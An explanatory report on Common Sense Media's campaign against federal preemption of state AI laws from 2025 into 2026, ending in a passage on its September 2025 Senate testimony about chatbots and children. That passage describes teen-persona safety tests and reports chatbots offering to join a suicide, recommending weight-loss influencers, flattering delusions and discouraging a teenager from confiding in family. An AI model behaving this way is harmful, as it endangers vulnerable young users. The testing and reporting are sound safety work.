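# Common Sense Media's federal AI lobbying and its opposition to preemption of state AI laws

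## Common Sense Media and the proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws

Common Sense Media is a San Francisco nonprofit that rates films, games, apps and other media for families. It also lobbies lawmakers on children's safety, and since May 2025 it has campaigned against federal proposals to stop US states from enforcing their own AI laws. The first proposal was a ten-year moratorium that House Republicans wrote into that year's tax and spending bill. The Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, but Republican leaders revived the idea within months.

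James Steyer founded Common Sense Media in 2003 and is still its chief executive. The group is best known for its age ratings and reviews. Its researchers also survey families about technology and publish risk assessments of AI products, which are safety tests that staff often run from accounts posing as teenagers. Robbie Torney, who leads its AI programs, presented such findings at a Senate hearing in September 2025. Danny Weiss, the chief advocacy officer, leads its lobbying. According to the group's *Statement on House Vote to Advance Reconciliation Bill Banning State AI Regulation* (2025), its materials have over 150 million users worldwide and reach 1.4 million educators a year. These figures count users of the materials rather than members or supporters of the group.

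Weiss also appears as a registered lobbyist in ProPublica's *Lobbying by COMMON SENSE MEDIA*, which draws on federal filings. A second registration, in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Common Sense Media*, names Shawn Smeallie, who handled legislative affairs in a Bush White House, and Julie Philp, a former aide to several House Republicans. ProPublica cautions that people on these lists may no longer work for Common Sense Media.

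Common Sense Media has pursued much of its agenda in state legislatures. The clearest example is California's AB 1064, which the group sponsored in 2025, meaning that it proposed the bill and worked for its passage. The bill would have barred companies from offering children AI companions (chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support) that could foreseeably do things such as encourage self-harm or engage in sexually explicit exchanges. The legislature passed it in September, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on October 13, arguing that such broad restrictions might end up keeping minors off these products altogether. He signed a milder chatbot law, SB 243.

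The bill failed in California, and the federal government played no part in its failure. But if Congress had enacted the moratorium that summer, Newsom's signature would probably have had little effect, because California could not have enforced the law.

### Floors, ceilings and a moratorium

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. How much state law it displaces depends on whether Congress sets a floor, a minimum standard that leaves states free to pass stricter laws, or a ceiling, a standard that states may not exceed.

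Suppose a state bans chatbots from playing a romantic partner to anyone under 18, and Congress then passes a law that only requires companies to label the feature. If the federal law is a floor, companies must label the feature everywhere and also turn it off for minors in that state. If the federal law is a ceiling, the state can't enforce its ban, and companies can offer the feature to minors there as long as they label it.

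The 2025 moratorium, a third kind of measure, would have stopped the state from enforcing its ban without requiring anyone to show a label. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, distinguishes a moratorium from preemption in the strict sense because a moratorium pauses state authority temporarily and need not replace it with a federal standard. The center concluded that the moratorium would have had much the same practical effect as broad preemption. It prefers a federal floor modeled on the Clean Air Act. California used the room that law left to states to set stricter vehicle emissions rules, and more than a dozen other states adopted them.

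### The House clause

The simplest version of the ban is in *HR 1*, which the U.S. House of Representatives passed on May 22, 2025. It would have barred state and local governments, for ten years from enactment, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The last term was broad, covering any computational process, derived from AI or from plain statistical modeling, that issues a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making".

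Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, pointed out in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that states could still have passed new AI laws. She thought they were unlikely to do so if they could not enforce them.

The clause exempted laws whose main purpose and effect was to help companies deploy AI or to speed up permits and procurement. It also exempted requirements under federal law, requirements under "generally applicable" law that treated AI the same way as other systems doing a comparable job, and any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty. It allowed reasonable, cost-based fees.

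The loosely drafted text joined all of these conditions except the criminal one with "and". Read literally, it required a law to meet every one of them, so an ordinary consumer protection statute that did nothing to promote AI would not have qualified. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) took the more natural view that these were separate exemptions.

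The clause would have prohibited states from enforcing their AI laws, but it carried no financial penalty. It appeared alongside $500 million in funding for the Commerce Department's own computer systems, and no state grant depended on compliance.

The moratorium would predictably block a law like AB 1064, which imposes the kind of civil requirements on AI system design that the moratorium was written to stop. Its effect on older child safety laws about social media is less certain. Haykel rated it "possible" that the moratorium would void New York's 2024 restrictions on addictive feeds for minors, a Connecticut law limiting the use of minors' data for profiling and targeted ads, and Utah's ban on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for minors. Haykel noted that such laws did not seem to be the intended target, but an algorithm that chooses the next video fits the definition of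 an automated decision system quite well.

### The Senate ties it to broadband money

Republicans were moving the bill by budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets budget bills pass the Senate by simple majority and limits what they may contain. A bare ban on state laws is hard to present as a budget item. Americans for Tax Reform, a conservative group that backed the moratorium, said the House text was unlikely to survive the Senate's review for this reason. It said Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote the text so that it would have a more substantial effect on the budget.

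Cruz found that effect in the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, a $42.45 billion fund for extending high-speed internet. TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reprints the June 5 draft. The draft added $500 million to the program, barred the government from committing any of the program's money to a state that enforced AI laws, and let federal officials take back grants from states that did not comply. The ban still ran for ten years. It applied to every "eligible entity", meaning every state that could take part in the program, whether or not it accepted the new money. For that reason, the Center for American Progress considered the draft a freestanding ban with a passing reference to broadband.

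The exemptions were nearly the same as in the House text, except that they no longer covered criminal provisions. This left criminal laws on child safety open to preemption. The Center for American Progress cited a Utah statute that extends the definition of child sexual abuse material to images made with AI. A chatbot law such as AB 1064 would have fared no better than under the House clause, and its state could now also have lost broadband grants.

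Cruz narrowed the condition after the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on what reconciliation allows, raised concerns. According to Reuters' *US Senate debates whether to adopt revised state AI regulation ban* (2025), the condition had covered the whole $42 billion fund and would now cover only the new $500 million. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, the draft's backers called the pause voluntary, saying a state would have to pause enforcement "if - and only if" it chose to take a share of the new money.

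Cantwell disputed this in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*. The revised draft still blocked commitments of money under "this section", which meant the entire broadband statute. Utah, for example, had been allocated $317 million but had not yet committed it to the companies that would lay the cables. On Cantwell's reading, Utah could not do so until it certified that it had stopped enforcing its AI laws, even if it never asked for money from the new fund.

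After subtracting the draft's $25 million for negotiating contracts, the new fund averages less than $10 million per state. If only that money was at stake, a state like California could turn it down with little loss and keep enforcing its AI laws. If Cantwell was right, a state that refused could lose all of its broadband money, so the pause was not really voluntary.

### The Blackburn-Cruz revision

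Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and a leading critic of the moratorium, announced a compromise with Cruz on Sunday, June 29. The text, the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, cut the moratorium to five years. It also addressed part of Cantwell's objection by explicitly tying the funding bar and the certification to the new $500 million. But if a state took any of the new money and then enforced an AI law, federal officials could still cancel "grant funds awarded" to it, and that clause did not limit the loss to the new money. Cantwell also argued that the Commerce Secretary could pressure states to take the new money by refusing to approve their broadband plans unless they did.

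The bigger change was to the exemptions. The draft now listed child online safety and child sexual abuse material among its examples of generally applicable law, along with unfair business practices and the use of a person's voice or likeness. But such a law was exempt only if it addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". The draft did not restore the exemption for criminal provisions.

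Those five words could have undone the promise. In *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded that the burden test most likely applied to every law on the list, partly because a comma separated it from the last item. Their example was Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers from AI imitations of their voices and was one of the laws Blackburn wanted to save. Nearly all of the act's burden falls on AI companies, so a court could easily call it disproportionate. Arnold and Bullock expected that private companies would be able to sue on that ground.

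The same reasoning applies to a chatbot law for children, perhaps with more force. AB 1064 covers only AI companions, so it is doubtful whether it counts as generally applicable, and all of its burden falls on AI. A statute covering every online service that children use, including chatbots, would have had a better chance. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect...*, Cantwell listed state chatbot bills that the amendment would block. They included a New York bill that would have required chatbot companies to provide suicide hotline information when self-harm came up, and a Minnesota bill that would have kept minors from using companion chatbots for recreation.

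Supporters disagreed. *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, published by the free-market think tank R Street, argued that the new wording was only a clarification, since every version had exempted generally applicable law. That is partly fair, and naming child online safety did give states a new argument in court. But they would still have had to win it one law at a time, with broadband money at risk in the meantime.

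Steyer rejected the revision the next day, June 30. In a statement, Common Sense Media (2025) complained that the senators had written it "without our input" after working with the group for years on national rules for children's online safety. Cruz offered the amendment on Blackburn's behalf on July 1, and it was withdrawn the same day (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Amendment 2602 to Senate Amendment 2360*, 2025).

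### The case for one national rule, and the reply

Supporters of the moratorium argued that if Ohio and Oregon wrote conflicting rules for chatbots, a company offering the same chatbot in both states would have to build two products or apply the stricter rule to everyone. "AI doesn't understand state borders," Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025), adding that the Constitution gives the federal government authority over interstate commerce. The Senate Commerce Committee argued in its paper, on democratic grounds, that no single state should be able to set AI rules for the whole country, as a large state in effect can.

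Another argument for the moratorium was the cost of complying with many different state laws. Americans for Tax Reform counted thousands of state proposals and argued that companies could not possibly comply with fifty sets of laws, even if few of the proposals were outrageous individually. It wanted Congress to follow the example of the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which stopped states from taxing internet access. Among opponents of the moratorium, Haykel accepted that preemption could spare startups high compliance costs, and the Center for American Progress acknowledged that small firms' worries "may not be baseless".

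Supporters also warned that a slow and divided America would lose the AI race to China. This was the weakest part of the case as they presented it, because the committee's paper contained no estimate of how much state laws were holding American developers back, and several of the disputed laws had not yet taken effect.

Opponents replied that these arguments supported a national rule, which the moratorium did not contain. In its statement after the Senate vote, Common Sense Media (2025) objected that the ban offered "nothing in return at the federal level". Steyer had said in May that Congress had passed only one AI safety law, presumably the Take It Down Act on intimate images, and had done nothing about AI companions. The Center for American Progress added that the Internet Tax Freedom Act was a poor precedent because it dealt with one well-defined activity. It also said that big technology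 companies had themselves opposed federal privacy bills that would have given them a common standard.

R Street's point about general law is the best answer to this. States would have kept their laws against deceptive business practices, and injured families could still have sued under common law, subject to the new burden test. But these remedies mostly apply after someone has been hurt, so they are a poor substitute for a rule like AB 1064's, which would have required a company to make its chatbot safe before a child could use it.

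In the same May statement, Steyer urged Congress to write national rules. The dispute was over whether Congress should do so before blocking state laws. Blackburn came to share Steyer's view that it should, and turned against her own amendment. She said that Congress could not block the states until it had passed laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill to protect minors on online platforms.

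## The campaign against preemption, from the 2025 moratorium to the 2026 proposals

Common Sense Media first objected to the moratorium on May 12, 2025, while the proposal was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In the group's *Statement on House Reconciliation Bill Banning State AI Regulation for 10 Years* (2025), Steyer warned that states would be unable to address "almost anything that touches AI" and asked the committee to reject the language, but the committee kept it. Over the next seven weeks, the group campaigned against the moratorium with letters, a poll and a petition, usually alongside other organizations.

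### Letters, a poll and a petition

On May 21, the day before the House vote, a coalition of 77 advocacy organizations asked congressional leaders to reject the moratorium. Common Sense Media led the coalition with the AI policy group Encode, the children's advocacy group Fairplay, and the Young People's Alliance. In excerpts that Common Sense Media (2025) released, the signers argued that wiping out state laws without new federal protections would give AI companies "no rules, no accountability, and total control".

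They also wrote that the provision would block states from "enacting any AI-related legislation". This overstated the House text, which barred enforcement rather than enactment and had exemptions. The complaint about missing federal protections was accurate.

The poll came out on May 29, a week after the House vote. The polling firm Echelon Insights surveyed 1,022 voters, which implies a sampling error of about three percentage points. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) includes results for all voters and for Republicans, whose party controlled the Senate, but not for Democrats or independents.

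| Position | All voters | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned about children seeing highly sexualized AI content | 93% | 95% |
| Agree that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade" | 81% | 78% |
| Say Congress should not prohibit state AI rules, because that could roll back protections for children | 70% | 68% |
| Oppose putting a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in the budget bill | 59% | 50% |

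The wording of several questions favored the sponsor's view. The "sidelines" statement began by describing AI advances as exciting but risky, which few people would dispute, and then described the moratorium in its opponents' terms. The question behind the 70% figure included a reason for only one of the answers. Another question had voters choose between protecting children from online dangers and generally avoiding regulation for the sake of growth. They chose protection by 86% to 7%, but a voter who wanted a single national child safety law could have chosen protection and still supported the moratorium.

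The question about the budget bill was the plainest. Opposition to the provision was 22 points lower than agreement with the "sidelines" statement, and 28 points lower among Republicans. A majority of voters still opposed the provision, and Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%, a gap too wide to explain by sampling error. The poll is decent evidence that the moratorium was unpopular, but much weaker evidence for Steyer's claim in the same release that "the American people hate it". In *The AI law moratorium isn’t dead yet*, an op-ed published in The Hill after the Senate vote, Steyer accused some in Congress of defying "the will of four in five Americans". That figure matches the "sidelines" result, but the share who opposed the provision itself was closer to three in five.

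The petition was made public on June 17 with more than 60,000 signatures. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* (2025) lists Consumer Reports, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Accountable Tech and Public Citizen among its coordinators, with ten more organizations in support. The release doesn't break down the signatures by organization, so the total shows little about Common Sense Media's own reach. The group also encouraged people to contact their senators directly. In *When Big Tech Wins, Kids Lose*, Gorton, one of its teen advocates, asked readers to press the majority leader, John Thune, and New York's two senators, both Democrats whose votes were probably not in doubt.

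### The last days before the vote

Steyer had argued from the start that a ban on state AI laws was not a budget matter and did not belong in a reconciliation bill. The Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision could stay, so opponents needed votes to remove it. On June 22, Common Sense Media (2025) called the ruling disappointing and promised to work with allies in Congress to strip the provision out.

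The same four organizations released another coalition letter on June 28, this time with more than 140 groups, nearly double the number that signed in May. The passages that Encode AI (2025) quotes match the May letter word for word, including the reference to the House committee's text, which the Senate had since rewritten. Senator Blackburn shared the new letter that day and wrote of the organizations behind it, "We must stand with them."

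A day later Blackburn announced the compromise with Cruz. The new text named child online safety among its exemptions, and Blackburn may have thought it met the groups' concerns, but it did not. On June 30 Steyer urged senators to reject the amendment, though Common Sense Media's statement also said the group looked forward to working with both senators again. The same day, the group and its partners sent the Senate a new letter arguing that laws written specifically for AI would fail the amendment's burden test.

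Blackburn then abandoned the deal on the Senate floor. *The plan to trade kids safety rules for AI preemption*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes her as the "primary blocker" of the moratorium. The Senate struck the provision 99 to 1 early on July 1.

The opposition was less firm than that margin suggests. Only one senator voted to keep the moratorium, so nearly all of its supporters must have switched to voting for its removal. In a statement that day, Steyer acknowledged that "just hours earlier it looked like the moratorium might have survived" (Common Sense Media, 2025). The collapse of Blackburn's deal was probably decisive and led to the lopsided vote.

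### Credit for the vote

Common Sense Media shared credit for the victory. Steyer praised eight senators by name, starting with Blackburn, and said they had stood with "us and countless other organizations, attorneys general, state lawmakers, and parents". In the op-ed, he wrote that Congress had made the right call "even if they had to be nudged", but he did not say who had nudged them.

State officials did much of the campaigning against the moratorium. According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states*, attorneys general of 40 states and territories, from both parties, wrote to congressional leaders in May to oppose it. Some 260 state legislators and 17 Republican governors also objected. The moratorium would have taken power from these officials, and the Republicans among them could press Republican senators in a way that Common Sense Media, a San Francisco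 nonprofit, could not. Cantwell supplied much of the detailed legal case against each draft.

The best evidence for Common Sense Media's influence is Blackburn's use of the June 28 letter, which shows that a pivotal senator found the coalition's support worth advertising. It does not show that the letter changed her mind, because she negotiated a compromise immediately afterward. Steyer rejected that compromise shortly before Blackburn dropped it, and her stated reason, that Congress should first pass laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), was close to his position. But she had championed that bill for years and also had Tennessee's performers to consider. Common Sense Media was clearly one of the main organizers among the nonprofits. It is impossible to know whether the moratorium would have survived without the group's opposition, though the breadth of the opposition suggests it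 would have failed anyway.

### The defense bill and the executive order

In the op-ed, Steyer predicted that the moratorium would return, possibly inside the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy bill that Congress passes every year. Lawmakers are tempted to attach measures to it that might fail on their own. As Steyer predicted, Republicans were circulating new preemption language by mid-November 2025, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" on November 18, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025).

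Common Sense Media signed a letter against the plan the next day, this time as one of more than 200 signers. The letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), was also signed by unions, civil rights groups and environmental organizations, and it covered hiring, housing and health care as well as children. The signers also responded to the claim that states could rely on their general laws. A state may need to find out how an AI system works before it can show that the system discriminated against someone or caused an injury, and the signers argued that preemption would often make such transparency virtually impossible to obtain.

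State officials also mobilized again. Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban* reports that 36 attorneys general signed a letter, and more than 290 state legislators signed another, according to MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*. In December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise announced that the defense bill would not include preemption. MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* credits a coalition of parents, state lawmakers, faith leaders, unions and others. Because Congress held no recorded vote on the language this time, it is even harder than in July to say whose objections influenced the outcome.

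Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11 after a draft leaked on November 20 (DLA Piper, 2025). The draft would have set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to JURIST. In Common Sense Media's *Comment on Executive Order, “Ensuring A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence”* (2025), Steyer called the order an "outrageous betrayal" of the states and accused the White House of holding broadband money hostage, much as the Senate drafts had done.

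Steyer also said the order stripped states of their constitutional right to protect residents. That overstates the order's effect, because an executive order directs federal agencies and does not cancel state statutes. Shatorah Roberson of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law told PBS that the president has no authority to preempt state laws. The order could still discourage states by exposing them to lawsuits and the loss of federal funds.

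Early in 2026 Common Sense Media and 27 other organizations signed another letter to the Senate. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for Family Studies led the letter, which was timed to the thirtieth anniversary of Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from most liability for what their users post. MacKenzie reports in *On Section 230 Anniversary, Coalition Warns Against AI Law Preemption* that the signers feared broad preemption would give AI companies similar protection and leave injured families with little recourse.

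### The White House recommendations

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress legislative recommendations that combined preemption with some protections for children. According to IAPP's *Children's online safety, preemption highlight White House's AI policy recommendations*, these protections included tools for parents to manage privacy and screen time, and "commercially reasonable" age assurance (methods of estimating or verifying a user's age) on AI platforms.

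This proposal was harder to oppose than the moratorium because the White House was now offering something in return, but Common Sense Media still opposed it. In its *Statement on New White House Legislative Recommendations on AI* (2026), Steyer agreed that Congress should act quickly on the risks to children but said the group "fundamentally" disagreed with preempting state AI safety laws. He said Congress could "set the floor", and states should remain free to build on it or pass new laws of their own. The lack of federal protections had therefore been only part of the group's objection. Steyer's main reason for keeping state authority was that AI changes quickly and states legislate faster than Congress.

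A supporter of national rules could fairly reply that a federal floor would not resolve conflicts between state requirements. Steyer did not address this objection in his short statement.

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a narrower proposal, a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would have required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Supporters said states could still regulate how companies deploy AI.

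Common Sense Media joined more than 100 other signers in rejecting the draft on June 18. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), they argued that the distinction between development and deployment would break down in practice. If a state forbids a chatbot from helping someone build a bioweapon, the company has to train the model to refuse, and it can then say the state is regulating development. They cited California's AB 1064 as a warning. The bill applied to products offered to children, but critics had objected that it would force companies to change how they train and evaluate their models.

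The signers overstated their case when they claimed that training is the only way to stop dangerous behavior. A company could have complied with AB 1064 without retraining its companion chatbot, by keeping it away from children, so a court might well have treated the bill as a deployment rule. The signers' concern about the cost of settling that question in court was better founded. A company could raise the development argument against almost any state AI law, and an attorney general with a small budget might decline to bring a case that could take years, in which case preemption would weaken laws it did not cover.

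The signers' conclusion left a little more room for compromise than Steyer's statement in March. They wanted federal law to set minimum standards without limiting how far states could go beyond them, but added that Congress should not displace state laws until it was ready to offer "far stronger protections" in each area. On a generous reading, they might accept preemption in exchange for those protections. The draft fell far short of that, and they complained that it would not require any company to make its product safe.

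Other opponents included state lawmakers, who warned in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) that the draft would freeze a wide range of state laws while the technology was changing rapidly. Fairplay's *Statement* (2026), issued the day the draft was released, criticized it for ignoring key harms that chatbots had already caused children.

### The offer to trade preemption for online safety laws

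That same month the White House was negotiating a different package with Blackburn. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on June 8 that the package would combine preemption with the Senate version of KOSA, age verification requirements and the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorized digital replicas of people. Blackburn, who in 2025 had wanted KOSA passed before preemption, was now trying to pass them together.

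Accounts of the preemption differed. The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* described a three-year block on state AI regulation. Mitchell (2026), in *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats*, described a narrower measure that would displace state laws only on matters the package covered. Under that version, a state could probably have kept an AI hiring law unrelated to children or digital replicas.

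The offer put two of Common Sense Media's aims in conflict. The group had praised the Senate's KOSA, but it had also objected to preemption, including in a statement on the weaker House version. No public statement by the group on the June offer could be found. Its March statement suggests that it would have refused. On June 18 it signed a letter saying Congress should not have to "buy" good provisions with a ban on state regulation, but that letter concerned the Obernolte-Trahan draft. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that children's safety groups in general were uncomfortable with preempting state laws, but this does not establish what Common Sense Media would have accepted.

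The talks also ran into disagreements that had little to do with advocacy groups. Axios found White House factions divided over how broad the preemption should be, and the House and Senate far apart on child safety. On June 29 the House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 267 to 117. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Kids' safety package wins House approval* (2026) called its prospects of clearing both chambers dim. By mid-September Congress still had no consensus on AI rules, and Trump remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

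### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Republicans keep control until the new session begins in early January (News From The States, *GOP Congress faces funding deadline, farm bill, lengthy to-do list*, 2026), so they have a few weeks left to attach preemption to a year-end bill. As of early December, Congress had not enacted any general preemption of state AI laws.

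The new majority will find it hard to pass the federal floor that Common Sense Media wants. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that any AI bill must survive a veto from a president who favors light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, far more than the Democrats will have.

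Democratic control does not rule out preemption either, since Trahan, a Democrat, co-wrote the June draft. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. If it does, Common Sense Media will have to persuade Democrats as well as Republicans to let states pass stricter laws.

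## The September 2025 Senate testimony on chatbots and children

On September 16, 2025, eleven weeks after the Senate struck the moratorium, Common Sense Media presented its evidence on chatbots to the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. The hearing was about the harm that AI chatbots do to children. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired it, and Blackburn was among the seven senators who attended.

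Three of the five witnesses were parents. *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, records Megan Garcia's account of the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. Matthew Raine's son Adam died at 16 after confiding in ChatGPT. A Texas mother, listed as Jane Doe, said her son began to harm himself after a Character.AI chatbot brought up the idea, and that he was now in residential treatment. All three families had taken legal action against the companies. The other two witnesses were Torney and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association. Hawley had asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to attend or send someone, but no company testified.

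Torney, then Common Sense Media's senior director of AI programs, spoke directly after the parents and argued that their cases were "just the tip of the iceberg". As evidence, he cited surveys of how many teenagers use AI companions and tests of how chatbots respond to teenagers in trouble.

### The survey figures

Torney told the senators in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025) that 72% of teens have used AI companions. The figure comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a Common Sense Media report. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 for the report between April 30 and May 14, 2025. It drew 719 of them from a panel recruited by random sampling and 341 from a panel recruited by other means, then weighted the results to match the teenage population. The margin of error was 4.2 percentage points.

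NORC defined AI companions for respondents as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". The definition named Character.AI and Replika, covered ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them as companions, and excluded homework help. Robb and Mann warned that some respondents may have counted homework help anyway, which would inflate the results. *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot* (Klein, 2025) reports that Robb, Common Sense Media's head of research, raised the same doubt but thought the true number was probably still large.

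The 72% also includes anyone who had tried a companion once. Other survey answers relate more closely to the kinds of use that worried the senators.

| Use of AI companions | Share of all teens surveyed |
|---|---|
| Have ever used one | 72% |
| Use one at least a few times a month | 52% |
| Use one for social interaction or relationships, including practicing conversation | 33% |
| Use one every day | 13% |
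| Use one for emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| Use one for romantic or flirtatious interactions | 8% |

Torney's written statement was accurate on this point, but in his spoken remarks he said that "three in four teens are already using AI companions". He went back to "have used" when Durbin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked him to repeat the figure. Hawley, who introduced a chatbot bill called the GUARD Act after the hearing, later said that over 70% of American children "are now using" these products. The survey supports a figure of about 52% for current use, and only among teenagers, since it did not include anyone under 13. Torney could have made his case with the smaller figures in the table, which would still amount to a great many teenagers nationwide.

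His second figure, that only 37% of parents know their teen is using AI, came from an older survey on a different subject, *The Dawn of the AI Era* (Madden, Calvin and colleagues, 2024). Ipsos interviewed 1,045 pairs of parents and teenagers in the spring of 2024 about generative AI, meaning tools that produce text, images or other content on request (Ipsos, *Gen AI use for parents and teens*). Among parents whose teen reported using such a tool, 37% thought the child had done so and 23% thought the child never had (The Star, *Nearly a quarter of US parents are unaware*, 2024). The other 40% presumably weren't sure.

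So the 37% figure doesn't measure how many parents knew about their children's use of AI companions. Torney didn't claim that it did, but he gave the two figures one after the other, and Senator Katie Britt of Alabama soon combined them, saying that three in four children were using "this" and only 37% of parents were aware. A parent who knew that their child used ChatGPT for homework would have counted as aware in the 2024 survey, even if they didn't know that the child also used a companion chatbot. The share of parents who know about companions could well be lower than 37%, but neither survey measured it.

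### The tests

Common Sense Media ran its tests with Brainstorm, a mental health lab at Stanford Medicine. Testers used their teen accounts to hold conversations about self-harm, eating disorders, sex, dangerous activities and mental health crises. Torney described this as some of the most comprehensive independent safety testing of chatbots so far.

He concentrated on Meta AI, which Meta had built into Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook and which parents could not turn off. In tests published in August 2025, Meta AI intervened appropriately in only about one in five conversations in which a tester clearly mentioned suicide or self-harm. In one conversation, a tester posing as a 14-year-old said they were about to kill themselves. Meta AI told the tester to talk to someone but gave no crisis line or other resource. In another, it offered to take part in a suicide and later proposed a time.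 It also returned to the subject unprompted in later conversations. When a tester described symptoms of a serious eating disorder, it recommended weight-loss influencers.

Other companies' chatbots also failed. The version of Google's Gemini with teen protections praised a tester's supposed power to see the future after the tester described symptoms of a psychotic episode. ChatGPT did much the same with a tester who reported taking advice from shadowy gods. Torney wrote that ChatGPT had also encouraged this tester to distrust family members, but the exchange he printed is more mixed. ChatGPT agreed that the tester's mother might not understand, but it also asked whether the tester had talked to her and said that her failure to understand didn't mean she was trying to take anything away.

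Torney attributed these failures partly to companies designing chatbots to be agreeable and to keep people talking, which leads the chatbots to go along with users who need to be contradicted. Torney also said that a long conversation can crowd out the safety instructions the model received at the start. A chatbot that passes a short test might therefore still fail a teenager who has been talking to it for hours.

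Torney said that Meta had repeatedly claimed to have fixed the problems. His team still got harmful responses when it tested Meta AI again on Friday, September 12, and he told the senators that it had got them again the night before the hearing. The September 12 exchange in his written statement is milder than the August ones. The tester hinted at an eating disorder without naming it, and Meta AI took the remarks at face value, although it suggested a healthcare provider if the symptoms continued. The exchange showed that the safeguards still had gaps, but Torney gave no new figure to compare with the one in five, so the senators could not tell whether Meta AI had improved.

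### How much the tests can prove

People looking for failures wrote the prompts in all of these conversations. Blackburn read out a Meta spokesman's reply to an earlier Wall Street Journal report on sexual conversations with Meta's chatbots. The spokesman called the scenario "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The objection partly applies to the one-in-five figure. Torney did not say how many conversations the figure covered or how the testers decided what was appropriate. Even a precise figure would only describe responses to the testers' prompts, and teenagers in distress may write quite differently.

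That difference could make the true failure rate higher or lower. Torney said chatbots do worse when users hint at a problem than when they state it, and a frightened teenager may only hint at the problem.

Raine described a danger that a real child had faced. He testified that ChatGPT had discouraged Adam from letting his family see how close he was to suicide. Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota noted from Raine's written testimony that ChatGPT had also referred Adam to a suicide hotline several times. A chatbot can evidently give the response a crisis test requires and then continue the same conversation. The families' cases involved ChatGPT and Character.AI, while Torney's most detailed evidence was about Meta AI. Together, this evidence shows that several companies' products could fail badly and that such failures had affected some children, but not how many.

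In March 2026, the polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 for Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Of those who had used chatbots, 17% said one had told or shown them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age, and 8% said it had happened more than once. Only a third of the 17% had told a trusted adult. The question covered everything from a crude joke to encouragement of self-harm, and a child may not recognize bad advice as bad, so the 17% figure is not a rate of serious harm.

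Torney said little about possible benefits. He called it "false and dangerous" to claim that companions reduce loneliness and provide emotional support. His footnote for that claim cites a Harvard Business School working paper titled *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, but he did not explain what was wrong with the paper. In his own organization's survey, 39% of teenage companion users said they had practiced social skills with a companion and then used them in real life. These benefits are self-reported and don't outweigh a suicide, but a senator deciding whether to keep every teenager away from companions would have had reason to ask about them.

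### Four requests to Congress

Torney ended his written statement with four recommendations:

1. Companies should adopt robust age assurance and limit access to AI companions for everyone under 18, including conversations about mental health and emotional support.
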